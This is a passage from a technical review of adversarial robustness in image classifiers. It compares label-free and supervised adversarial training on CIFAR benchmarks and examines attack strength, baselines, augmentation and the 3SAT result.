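| AdvCL (with ImageNet) | 80.85 | 42.57 | 48.34 | 19.78 |
| ACL | 77.88 | 39.13 | 47.51 | 16.33 |
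| RoCL | 79.90 | 23.38 | 49.53 | 8.66 |
| AP-DPE | 78.30 | 16.07 | 47.91 | 4.17 |

On CIFAR-10, RoCL trails TRADES by 24 points under AutoAttack and ACL trails it by more than 8. Later methods have nearly closed the gap. The DeACL rerun is 0.55 points ahead of TRADES, ProFeAT is 0.58 behind and DynACL++ is 1.14 behind. A figure near 50% has a sampling error of about half a point even on all 10,000 test images, so DeACL, ProFeAT and TRADES are effectively tied.

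ProFeAT and DeACL trail TRADES in clean accuracy, by 2.1 and 3.7 points respectively. DeACL's gap weakens the paper's claim that the method has caught up, because TRADES can trade clean accuracy for robustness. In the original TRADES experiments, raising β from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points and raised accuracy under PGD by about 6. A TRADES network tuned down to DeACL's clean accuracy of 80% would probably be more robust than DeACL.

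On CIFAR-100, every label-free method has lower clean and robust accuracy than TRADES. ProFeAT comes closest, trailing by half a point under AutoAttack and 5.6 points in clean accuracy. DeACL trails by 7.5 points in clean accuracy. On this small network, then, most of the remaining gap is in clean accuracy.

The table combines results from different experiments. Addepalli and colleagues took the figures for AP-DPE, RoCL, ACL and AdvCL from Zhang and colleagues, who introduced DeACL, and their DynACL and DynACL++ figures match those of Luo and colleagues. When Luo and colleagues reran RoCL and ACL on CIFAR-10, RoCL reached 26.12% under AutoAttack, 2.7 points higher than in the table, and ACL reached 37.62%, 1.5 points lower.

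DeACL's score changed just as much between groups, rising from 45.31% to 48.15% when Addepalli and colleagues reran it with their own, more carefully tuned SimCLR teacher. Zhang and colleagues had already found that the score is sensitive to the self-supervised method used to train the teacher. DeACL scored 41.31% with a Barlow Twins teacher and 46.29% with a MoCo v2 teacher. The published spread for the DeACL rerun is only 0.05 points, but that covers three runs with the same teacher and settings. A difference of a point or two between figures from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

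### Larger networks

Addepalli and colleagues ran the same test on WideResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many parameters as ResNet-18.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (supervised) | 85.50 | 51.59 | 59.87 | 25.72 |
| DynACL++ | 80.97 | 45.50 | 52.60 | 20.58 |
| DeACL | 83.83 | 48.85 | 52.92 | 23.82 |
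| ProFeAT | 87.62 | 51.95 | 61.08 | 26.81 |

ProFeAT scores higher than TRADES in all four columns. Its 0.36-point lead in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is within sampling error, while its 1.09-point lead on CIFAR-100 is somewhat more convincing. Its lead in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 seems to depend on how TRADES is trained. In a separate experiment, Addepalli and colleagues trained TRADES with 5 attack steps, as in ProFeAT, instead of their usual 10. That network reached 61.05% on clean images, level with ProFeAT, and 25.77% under AutoAttack.

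The older self-supervised methods benefited much less from the larger network. On CIFAR-10, moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.0 points for TRADES and 4.9 for ProFeAT, but by only 0.7 for DeACL, and lowered it by 1.0 for DynACL++. DeACL, which ties with TRADES on ResNet-18, therefore trails it by 2.7 points on the larger network. DynACL++ may have been at a disadvantage, because Addepalli and colleagues ran it from the official code and Luo and colleagues had developed it on ResNet-18.

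Some of DeACL's clean deficit comes from the linear probe. When Addepalli and colleagues put a two-layer classifier on the frozen WideResNet, DeACL's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 83.60% to 85.66%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by its ten closest training images in feature space, reached 87.00%. DeACL's features evidently contain class information that a single linear layer can't fully use. However, the two-layer classifier lowered robust accuracy from 49.62% to 48.74% under GAMA, the fast substitute for AutoAttack.

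The CIFAR-100 results also include ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, but only for DeACL and ProFeAT. On ResNet-50, ProFeAT scored 59.34% on clean images and 25.86% under AutoAttack, against 53.30% and 23.00% for DeACL. ViT-B/16 is the largest of the four networks, with 86 million parameters. It had the highest clean accuracy, at 65.08% with ProFeAT and 61.34% with DeACL, but the lowest robust accuracy, at 21.52% and 17.49%.

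More parameters are therefore not enough to make a label-free network robust. The ViT result is hard to interpret beyond that, because its teacher was trained on ImageNet and the other teachers on CIFAR-100. There is also no TRADES result for this network, so it is unclear whether the gap to supervised training is larger or smaller on transformers.

### How the attack changes the ranking

The older test, 20-step PGD, would lead to a different conclusion than the AutoAttack scores above. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, DeACL (30.92%), ProFeAT (27.95%) and AdvCL (27.67%) all beat TRADES (26.22%) under PGD, but none of them beats it under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, DeACL leads TRADES by 2.8 points under PGD (57.09% to 54.29%) but trails it by 2.7 points under AutoAttack.

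The next table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD minus accuracy under AutoAttack, in points. The PGD figures used for the ResNet-18 values of DynACL and DynACL++ come from Luo and colleagues, and the rest come from Addepalli and colleagues.

| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1.75 | 3.08 | 2.70 | 3.14 |
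| AP-DPE | 2.15 | 2.06 | – | – |
| RoCL | 16.16 | 10.13 | – | – |
| ACL | 3.74 | 4.64 | – | – |
| AdvCL | 7.88 | 7.89 | – | – |
| DynACL | 3.36 | – | – | – |
| DynACL++ | 2.75 | – | 2.78 | 2.84 |
| DeACL, as first published | 8.64 | 10.40 | – | – |
| DeACL, rerun | 4.82 | 9.01 | 8.24 | 8.84 |
| ProFeAT | 2.53 | 5.34 | 2.55 | 5.15 |

PGD and AutoAttack search the same set of allowed images, so the difference in robust accuracy reflects how well they search. If the loss changes smoothly around an image, PGD gets close to the worst case by following the gradient in fixed steps, and a stronger attack finds little more. If the loss is bumpy or nearly flat, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a few steps away and PGD stalls, so a large difference is a sign of gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack succeeded on about 40% of the images that PGD had failed on against the RoCL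 model, compared with less than 4% against the TRADES model.

The raw difference between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy can mislead when robust accuracy is low. AP-DPE's drop of 2.06 points on CIFAR-100 is much smaller than RoCL's 10.13, but it is a third of the 6.23% accuracy AP-DPE had under PGD.

Addepalli and colleagues write that ProFeAT shows much less gradient masking than all baselines in every setting. Their figures support this in the comparison with DeACL, but not with every baseline. On CIFAR-100, the difference that indicates masking is larger for ProFeAT than for TRADES and ACL on ResNet-18, and larger than for TRADES and DynACL++ on WideResNet-34-10.

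A large difference between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy shows that PGD overestimates robustness, but it doesn't show why. *Dynamic Label Adversarial Training for Deep Learning Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports results for GAIRAT, a supervised method that gives some training images more weight than others. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, GAIRAT's accuracy is 59.54% under 20-step PGD and 40.30% under AutoAttack, a difference of 19 points. Under the C&W attack it is 45.57%. C&W also follows gradients, but instead of cross-entropy it uses the margin between the score of the correct class and the highest wrong score. So GAIRAT's gradients were mostly usable, and PGD was following the wrong loss. The same could be true of RoCL or DeACL, but we can't tell from their PGD and AutoAttack scores alone. AutoAttack is the figure to compare whatever the cause of the difference.

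GAIRAT uses labels and still has this problem. But the label-free methods in the table are affected more often, so comparisons that report only PGD tend to make label-free training look better than it is.

### The choice of supervised baseline

The gap depends almost as much on the supervised baseline as on the attack. Luo and colleagues presented DynACL++ as the first self-supervised method to outperform its supervised counterpart. On CIFAR-10, however, it beat their Madry-style network by only 0.23 points in robust accuracy, with clean accuracy 4.5 points lower, and it did not beat TRADES. On CIFAR-100 the choice of baseline hardly matters, since the Madry-style network scores 23.27% and TRADES 23.14%, both about 3 points above DynACL++.

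TRADES dates from 2019, and some newer supervised methods are stronger without using additional images. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) tested several of them on the same two networks in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*. These included TRADES-AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, and the researchers' own method, DAJAT, which trains on a lightly and a heavily altered version of each image. Two of the three researchers later worked on ProFeAT.

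The table compares these CIFAR-10 results with those from the linear probe. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. The methods marked "own" use the classifier trained with their encoder, which gives them an advantage over the probed methods.

| Method | Classifier | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry-style, Luo and colleagues | new linear layer | 84.35 / 46.23 | – |
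| TRADES, Addepalli and colleagues (2024) | new linear layer | 83.74 / 47.60 | 85.50 / 51.59 |
| ProFeAT, Addepalli and colleagues (2024) | new linear layer | 81.68 / 47.02 | 87.62 / 51.95 |
| Madry-style, Addepalli and colleagues (2022) | own | 81.12 / 48.75 | 86.07 / 52.19 |
| TRADES, *Dynamic Label Adversarial Training for Deep Learning Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* | own | – | 85.72 / 53.40 |
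| TRADES-AWP, Addepalli and colleagues (2022) | own | 80.47 / 49.87 | 85.19 / 55.69 |
| DAJAT, Addepalli and colleagues (2022) | own | 85.99 / 51.48 | 88.90 / 56.96 |

Replacing the classifier seems to lower a supervised network's score by two or three points. Luo and colleagues' Madry-style ResNet-18 scored 48.96% when they trained the encoder and classifier together, 2.7 points more than with the probe. For TRADES on WideResNet-34-10, the difference is 1.8 points, though it also reflects differences between two groups' training runs.

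DAJAT leads ProFeAT by 5.0 points under AutoAttack on WideResNet-34-10. If the probe accounts for two or three of those points, DAJAT still leads by about two or three. It also has higher clean accuracy. ProFeAT has therefore caught up with the TRADES encoder but probably not with the best supervised training on the same images.

The linear probe compares encoders, but someone with all the labels has no reason to discard a supervised network's classifier. With its own classifier, even plain TRADES reaches 53.40% on WideResNet-34-10, compared with 51.95% for ProFeAT with a linear probe. A fairer practical comparison would also use the labels to adversarially fine-tune the network pretrained without them, which changes the results again.

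### AutoAugment and starting weights

ProFeAT's student network has two advantages unrelated to labels. It trains on images altered by AutoAugment, a set of strong changes to colour, contrast and shape that a search algorithm selected for ordinary training. It also starts from the weights of its SimCLR teacher. Addepalli and colleagues don't state whether their TRADES network had either advantage. Supervised adversarial training usually starts from random weights and uses only light augmentation, meaning small shifts and horizontal flips.

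If TRADES was trained with the usual recipe, AutoAugment could account for ProFeAT's whole lead on CIFAR-100. When both teacher and student use light augmentation instead, ProFeAT's clean accuracy on WideResNet-34-10 drops from 61.05% to 56.57%, and its accuracy under the GAMA attack drops from 27.41% to 25.29%. One TRADES network, trained with a weaker 2-step attack, reached only 24.49% under GAMA, but the other TRADES networks in the same paper reached at least 59.87% on clean images and 25.87% under GAMA. ProFeAT without AutoAugment is less accurate than those networks on both measures.

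The same experiments suggest that ProFeAT's gain in robustness over DeACL came mainly from AutoAugment, and its gain in clean accuracy mainly from the projector and its losses. Adding AutoAugment to DeACL raised accuracy under GAMA from 24.66% to 27.13% and left clean accuracy at about 53%. Adding the projector and its losses as well raised clean accuracy to 62.01%, with accuracy under GAMA at 26.89%.

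Simply adding AutoAugment to TRADES would probably not have helped. When Addepalli and colleagues added it to a variant of TRADES on CIFAR-10 in 2022, accuracy under the GAMA attack fell from 50.00% to 48.11% on ResNet-18 and from 55.58% to 53.99% on WideResNet-34-10, while clean accuracy barely changed. They attribute the loss partly to the difference between heavily altered training images and unaltered test images. This evidence suggests that light augmentation was the better choice for a plain TRADES baseline, so using it wasn't unfair.

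Supervised training can benefit from AutoAugment, but it needs a more careful setup. DAJAT keeps separate batch-normalisation parameters for lightly and heavily altered images and uses only the set for lightly altered images at test time. It also trains the network to give similar predictions for all versions of an image. On WideResNet-34-10, adding one AutoAugment version of each image raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, compared with the same training on lightly altered images alone. ProFeAT leads TRADES by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100.

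Part of the gain comes from using AutoAugment, not just from processing each image twice. On ResNet-18, two lightly altered versions of each image gave 49.88% accuracy under GAMA, while one light and one AutoAugment version gave 51.27%. Addepalli and colleagues found that separate batch normalisation was essential, since sharing one set of parameters cut accuracy under GAMA from 51.81% to 43.57% when training used three AutoAugment copies of each image.

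The starting weights probably matter less. When Zhang and colleagues started DeACL's student from random weights instead of the teacher's, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 45.31% to 44.63% (ResNet-18). This 0.68-point drop is small, but still larger than ProFeAT's 0.36-point lead over TRADES on the larger network. That lead is too small to show that training without labels produces a more robust encoder.

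A rerun with the same images and starting weights for both methods would settle this, but it is unclear whether anyone has done one since 2024. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) uses a similar setup, with ResNet-18, 5-step PGD in training and a linear classifier trained on the same dataset as the encoder. However, it mainly studies the efficiency of self-supervised methods, comparing EMP-SSL, which learns from many patches of each image and typically trains for 30 epochs, with SimCLR, which trains for 500. It also tests robustness mostly with 20-step PGD and uses AutoAttack as a final check.

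### The gap in ordinary training

Luo and colleagues put the gap between supervised and self-supervised learning on CIFAR-10 at under 1 point with ordinary training, but at more than 8 points in robust accuracy with adversarial training (46.2% for supervised training against 37.6% for ACL). This suggested that the lack of labels caused a problem specific to adversarial training. But their 8-point figure leaves out DeACL, which had already reached 45.31% in 2022.

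More recent figures also indicate that labels matter little for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) lists 91.40% for a supervised encoder and 90.98% to 94.67% for seven self-supervised ones, six of which beat it. The networks differ from those behind the figure of under 1 point, so these results support the general pattern but not the exact size of the gap.

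On CIFAR-100 the pattern is nearly the opposite. Addepalli and colleagues report that with standard training, a WideResNet-34-10 reaches 80.86% accuracy with labels and 70.85% with SimCLR and a linear classifier, a gap of 10 points. After adversarial training, clean accuracy is 59.87% for TRADES and 61.08% for ProFeAT, a drop of about 21 points for the supervised network and 10 for the label-free one. Even without AutoAugment, ProFeAT's clean accuracy would be only about 3 points below TRADES's. A small gap after adversarial training can therefore arise because the supervised network lost more accuracy, even if the label-free network started with worse features.

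## Has label-free training overtaken supervised training?

According to one published result, label-free training has overtaken supervised training by a wide margin. *3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that its ResNet-18 reaches 66.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.55% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.54% and 84.59% for the supervised ResNet-18 it uses as a baseline. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a challenge.

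The 66.79% figure comes from adversarial full fine-tuning with all 50,000 labels. The claim is therefore that supervised adversarial training works better after label-free pretraining than on its own.

### How 3SAT works

Like BYORL, 3SAT builds on BYOL, in which an online network learns to match a slowly changing target network. One training step works as follows.

1. Make two strongly augmented views of an image and compute the ordinary BYOL loss between them, without any attack.
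2. Take the original image x, without augmentation. Run 5 steps of PGD to find the perturbation δ that moves the online prediction for x + δ furthest from the target network's output for x.
3. Update the online network to lower

BYOL loss(two views) + s(t) · d( target(x), online(x + δ) )

Here d is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity of the two vectors, as in BYORL. The weight s(t) rises with the epoch t:

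s(t) = max( 0, (t − W) / (K − W) )

K, the total number of epochs, is 1,000, and W is the length of a warm-up without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, W is 0, so the weight is 0.1 at epoch 100 and 0.5 at epoch 500. On CIFAR-100, W is 200, so the weight reaches 0.5 at epoch 600.

RoCL, ACL and BYORL attack augmented views. Fang and colleagues attack the original image because a real attacker would do the same, and because matching two views is already hard without a perturbation. When they attacked augmented views instead, the adversarial loss stayed high and the network failed to learn even clean images. Their method needs only one perturbation per step, while ACL needs two.

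Using the original image increases the risk of collapse. An image and its perturbed copy are nearly identical, so the easiest way to match them is to give every image the same output. 3SAT collapsed when the adversarial loss had its full weight from the start. Increasing the weight during training lets the encoder learn useful features first.

On CIFAR-100, a warm-up helps further. With a standard linear probe, 200 epochs of warm-up raised clean accuracy from 51.06% to 57.89% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.96% to 28.04%. Longer warm-ups of up to 800 epochs raised clean accuracy to 60.68%, but robust accuracy stayed between 27% and 29%.

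Fang and colleagues also dropped ACL's separate batch-normalisation parameters for clean and perturbed images. With one shared set, 3SAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.73%. With separate sets, it was 38.42% using the perturbed-image parameters and 15.61% using the clean-image parameters. Jiang and colleagues, however, had found that sharing one set harmed ACL's training. Both findings may be right, since the two methods pass different images through the network.

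### The reported results

The table gives the results Fang and colleagues report for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. DynACL-AIR is DynACL with an extra loss term that encourages stable features.

| Pretraining | Standard linear probe | Adversarial linear probe | Adversarial full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 79.32 / 37.62 | 76.57 / 40.91 | 82.11 / 49.46 |
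| DynACL | 77.41 / 45.04 | 72.87 / 45.72 | 81.84 / 50.54 |
| DynACL-AIR | 78.08 / 45.17 | 77.42 / 46.01 | 82.14 / 50.60 |
| 3SAT | 89.14 / 49.73 | 88.23 / 54.81 | 93.55 / 66.79 |

With a standard linear probe, 3SAT leads DynACL-AIR by 4.6 points in robust accuracy, but Fang and colleagues did not compare it with DeACL or ProFeAT. Its lead over DeACL, as rerun by Addepalli and colleagues, would be 1.6 points. 3SAT would beat their TRADES encoder by 5.4 points on clean images and 2.1 points under AutoAttack.

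The probe results are stronger on CIFAR-100, where 3SAT's robust accuracy of 28.04% is 4.9 points above TRADES and its clean accuracy is only 1.2 points lower. On STL-10, 3SAT scores 83.97% on clean images, 11.7 points above DynACL-AIR, and 48.20% under AutoAttack, only 0.5 points above. Different groups trained these networks, so a lead of one or two points means little, but the CIFAR-100 lead over TRADES is larger than the differences described above between reruns of the same method.

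The most surprising figure is 3SAT's 17-point gain in robust accuracy from full fine-tuning, starting from 49.73% under the standard probe. Fang and colleagues give full fine-tuning scores for five other label-free methods, which range from 26.12% to 45.17% under the standard probe. After full fine-tuning, all five score between 45.02% and 50.60%, roughly the same as Madry-style training from scratch on this network.

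3SAT also does well with few labels. Fine-tuned with 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels (500), it scores 83.33% on clean images and 52.25% under AutoAttack. With 10%, it scores 90.11% and 60.64%. DynACL++ scores 46.95% under AutoAttack with 1% of the labels and 48.56% with 10%. If these figures are right, 3SAT is more robust with 500 labels than DynACL-AIR is with 50,000.

### Was the comparison fair?

The supervised reference appears to have had more training images than 3SAT. Its scores are identical to those RobustBench lists for a ResNet-18 that Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) trained on CIFAR-10 plus 10 million synthetic images in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*. Fang and colleagues mention no additional images for 3SAT. They give a setting for "the CIFAR-10 with STL-10 dataset", which could mean a mixture, but most likely refers to each dataset separately, since they report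 separate results for the two.

3SAT's lead would be larger under a stricter comparison that excluded supervised networks trained with added images. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a set of rules for comparing fast supervised methods, bans both real and synthetic additions to the training set because they make it hard to tell whether the algorithm or the data caused an improvement. Without added images, the most robust ResNet-18 on RobustBench is a DAJAT network at 52.48%, a point higher than the version compared with ProFeAT above. 3SAT would lead it by 14.3 points. Supervised ResNet-18 results have changed little in newer work. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% for a fast supervised method, and only a slower, multi-step method beats it in that paper's comparison.

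So the data do not explain 3SAT's lead. The testing is harder to judge. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned for 25 epochs but don't state the loss, the learning rate or the attack. They name AutoAttack as the test but don't give the budget ε, the version of AutoAttack or the number of training runs. The RobustBench figures are for ℓ∞ 8/255, so if 3SAT was tested at a smaller ε, the comparison would overstate its robustness.

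This matters more because Fang and colleagues seem to have taken the other figures from earlier work. The supervised scores match RobustBench, and the standard-probe scores for RoCL, ACL, AdvCL and DynACL match those of Luo and colleagues. So if their test differed from the usual one, the difference would have affected only 3SAT's scores.

They also didn't apply the same fine-tuning to an ordinary BYOL encoder or a network with random weights. Without those two controls, it is unclear how much of the 66.79% comes from adversarial pretraining and how much from the fine-tuning recipe.

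3SAT's clean accuracy is also unusually high. Bunzel found no robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget that matched the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture. Where the two could be compared directly, the robust models were 4.8 to 7.8 points behind. 3SAT's 93.55% is half a point above Bunzel's figure for an ordinary ResNet-18. BYOL pretraining might explain some of 3SAT's lead, since it could also raise the clean accuracy of a non-robust network.

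The effect of the number of attack steps is also unclear. BYORL gained almost no robustness from training with 5 ordinary PGD steps, yet 3SAT also uses 5 and its frozen encoder reaches 49.73% robust accuracy. 3SAT's attack on the original image may explain the difference, but Fang and colleagues didn't test 3SAT with more steps.

Their tables contain at least two apparent errors, neither of which affects the main result. They list RoCL's robust accuracy under the adversarial probe on CIFAR-10 as 8.72%, which is its CIFAR-100 score from another table. They also give the gain in clean accuracy over DynACL++ with 1% of labels as 7.06 points, but the scores differ by 6.56.

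Someone could check that result with fairly little computation, since Fang and colleagues link to their code and pretraining took them about 14 hours on one graphics card. They don't mention releasing trained weights, which others would need to run AutoAttack on the same network without retraining it. RobustBench did not list 3SAT as of April 2026.

*An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* makes a similar claim for CF-AMC-SSL, a faster method that learns from many crops of each image and reportedly beats a robust supervised network in both clean and robust accuracy. But the method's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the AutoAttack comparison is 75.78%, eight points below that of the TRADES encoder of Addepalli and colleagues, so the supervised network was probably weak.

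### The best supervised results

The reference that Fang and colleagues call the state of the art in supervised adversarial training holds that position only for ResNet-18. The table lists leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at ℓ∞ 8/255, as of April 2026. Robust accuracy is the lowest figure from any attack RobustBench accepts, which can be slightly below the AutoAttack figure.

| Network | Added training images | Clean | Robust |
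|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 85.71 | 52.48 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 million synthetic | 84.59 | 55.54 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | none | 86.10 | 58.09 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | real images | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 92.16 | 67.73 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The best supervised network is 6.9 points more robust than 3SAT. With 66.79% robust accuracy, 3SAT would rank eleventh on this list, behind ten models that all use much larger networks and synthetic images. Its closest competitor among small networks is the PreActResNet-18, a ResNet-18 with the operations in each block reordered. 3SAT would lead it by 8.3 points, even though the PreActResNet-18 used 100 million synthetic images and 3SAT used none of them.

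RobustBench also corrects the 75.28% that Bunzel's survey gives for the most robust model. That model is the 73.71% network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that removes small variations in the network's features. An attack that computes gradients using a smooth approximation of the operation lowers the model's score to 73.10%, less than the network scores without MeanSparse.

### Why more images help supervised training

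Added images make a large difference to the best supervised results. In one 2020 paper on the leaderboard, a WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% with CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% with additional real images. Later groups used synthetic images instead, and the same design reached 64.20% with 1 million, 66.10% with 100 million, and 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator. Those groups also changed other parts of the training, so the images may not account for the whole increase.

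The synthetic images come from a generative model, which can itself be trained on nothing but CIFAR-10. It may seem odd that this helps, since the generator has seen no new photographs. Sehwag and colleagues explain the benefit by measuring a classifier's robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest one it gets wrong. For a classifier trained on synthetic images,

robustness on real images ≥ robustness on the training images − generalization penalty − distribution-shift penalty

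The generalization penalty is the robustness lost on new images from the same source. It is large when a network has memorised a small training set. The distribution-shift penalty is the robustness lost because synthetic images differ from real ones.

In a made-up example, a network trained on 50,000 real images withstands changes of 12 brightness steps on its training images but loses 5 of those steps to the generalization penalty, leaving 7. A network trained on 10 million synthetic images withstands 11 steps on its training images and loses 1 to generalization and 2 to distribution shift, leaving at least 8. If a poor generator raised the loss from distribution shift to 5, only 5 steps would be guaranteed.

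Sehwag and colleagues proved that the distribution-shift penalty cannot exceed the conditional Wasserstein distance between real and synthetic images. To find this distance, one pairs the real and synthetic images in each class to minimize the average difference within pairs, then averages over the classes. Because this distance is hard to calculate from samples, they instead trained a classifier to tell real images from synthetic ones while an attacker perturbed both. The faster its accuracy fell as the perturbations grew, the closer the two sets were. By this measure, diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, were better generators than the older generative adversarial networks.

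The 73.71% network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it with the TRADES loss (β = 5) and 10-step PGD. To find out what limits robustness, they trained many networks of different sizes on different numbers of synthetic images and fitted the adversarial loss with

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

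N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E also depend on the quality of the images. A larger network reduces only the first term, so reducing the second requires more images. This fits the RobustBench results, where models trained with 100 million synthetic images beat comparable ones without added images by 9.0 points on WideResNet-70-16 and by 6.0 on the 18-layer networks.

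The two groups disagree about how to measure image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues used FID, a standard score for how closely generated images resemble real ones, and predicted results for generators left out of their fit. Sehwag and colleagues found that FID did not predict which generator would improve robustness most. They compared diffusion models with generative adversarial networks, while Bartoldson and colleagues used only diffusion models and close relatives, for which FID may be more reliable.

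Unlabelled real images can help in much the same way. TRADES can apply its stability term to them directly and use pseudo-labels for its classification term. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with unlabelled images in 2019 scores 59.53% on RobustBench, still higher than any listed model trained without added images. Self-supervised training could use the same unlabelled or synthetic images, but Fang and colleagues didn't try this with 3SAT.

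Adding images has diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. They also predict that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best network. In a small test, people also reached about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack had changed some of them so much that the original label no longer fitted.

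## Why does training without labels tend to give less robustness?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why early label-free methods such as ACL were much less robust than supervised training. First, contrastive learning alters its training images so heavily that they stop resembling the test images. Second, it trains the network to tell individual images apart, although the final task is to tell classes apart. Third, some of its training pairs pull together features that should be far apart or push apart features that should be close.

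For each explanation, at least one group has changed the suspected cause, retrained the network and measured the result. This is better evidence than comparing already trained networks, which can only show that two properties occur together. But most of these experiments changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributes.

### Strong augmentation

Contrastive methods alter images much more than supervised adversarial training does, sometimes cropping them to a tenth of their area or turning them grey. They need these changes to learn about classes without labels. Photographs of two different cats can look alike after heavy cropping and recolouring, so training a model to represent views of the same photograph similarly also makes its representations of the two cats more similar. When the changes are weaker, this overlap is rare and clean accuracy falls sharply.

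Luo and colleagues measured two side effects of strong augmentation. The first is a mismatch between the augmented training images and the unmodified test images. They measured it with maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of how much two sets of samples differ, and found it was about six times as large with contrastive augmentation as with supervised augmentation. A network trained with contrastive augmentation therefore learns to resist attacks on images unlike the ones it will be tested on.

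They then measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes. With supervised augmentation, it was more than 16/255, twice the usual attack budget. If two images are closer than that, some third image lies within 8/255 of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. With contrastive augmentation, the smallest distance was close to zero, probably because some CIFAR-10 photos contain plain black or white areas. A small crop from a cat photo can therefore be identical to one from a bird photo.

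This second measurement is less worrying than it sounds. Luo and colleagues augmented each of the 50,000 images 50 times and took the minimum over all the results, so a single pair of black crops is enough to make the figure zero. The minimum doesn't show how often such pairs occur in training.

Luo and colleagues ran a more direct test by retraining at different augmentation strengths s, where s = 0 means only horizontal flips and s = 1 means the full contrastive augmentation. ACL normally uses s = 1 and scores 37.62% under AutoAttack (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, standard linear probe). The best compromise between clean and robust accuracy was around s = 0.5, which scored 41.79%. That closes about half of the gap to the supervised network's 46.23%, but clean accuracy fell somewhat.

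DynACL instead starts with strong augmentation and weakens it in steps:

s(t) = 1 − ⌊t/K⌋ · K/T

Here t is the current epoch, T the total number of epochs (1,000), K the number of epochs between steps (50), and the brackets mean rounding down. The strength is 1 at the start, 0.5 at epoch 500 and 0.05 for the last 50 epochs. The smallest allowed crop grows from 10% of the image to 55% and then to about 96%. The network is meant to learn useful features from heavily altered images first, and then become robust on images that look like the test set.

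DynACL also changes the loss during training. ACL gives its clean and adversarial contrastive losses equal weight, while DynACL uses

(1 − w) · clean loss + (1 + w) · adversarial loss, with w = ⅔ · (1 − s)

By the end, the adversarial loss has more than four times the weight of the clean loss. With both changes, robust accuracy rose to 45.04%, only 1.2 points below the supervised network's.

Weaker augmentation explains only part of DynACL's 7.4-point gain over ACL, since DynACL also changes the loss weights. Luo and colleagues tested the two changes separately only in DynACL++, which adds a final phase of training on cluster labels. With that phase, ACL scores 43.24%. Weakening the augmentation while keeping the loss weights equal raises this to 44.81%, and changing the loss weights as well raises it to 46.46%, so each change adds about 1.6 points in this setting. DynACL also borrows two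 techniques from BYOL, but these made almost no difference to robust accuracy.

Luo and colleagues found that strong augmentation also harms supervised adversarial training. Some of the robustness lost when training without labels therefore comes from strong augmentation, which supervised training can do without, rather than from the missing labels.

In ProFeAT, however, adding AutoAugment, which is also a strong augmentation, made DeACL about 2.5 points more robust on CIFAR-100. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that a label-free student needs more varied images because its training task is further from the final one. The student's task is also easier than an ACL network's, because it matches the features of a teacher that sees a lightly altered image, whereas ACL matches two heavily altered views to each other. So the harm from strong augmentation seems to depend on what the network has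 to match. 3SAT avoids this harm by attacking the original image.

### Telling images apart and telling classes apart

A contrastive attack succeeds if it makes the encoder confuse a photograph of a cat with any other photograph, even one of another cat, whereas an attack on a classifier has to make the cat look like a member of a different class. An encoder could therefore learn to resist contrastive attacks and still be vulnerable to attacks on a classifier.

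In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) trained a ResNet-50 encoder on CIFAR-10 with an adversarial contrastive loss, then froze it and added a linear classifier. Accuracy was 70.13% on clean images and 65.88% under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255 that used the contrastive loss. It fell to 11.91% when the attack used the classifier's cross-entropy loss instead.

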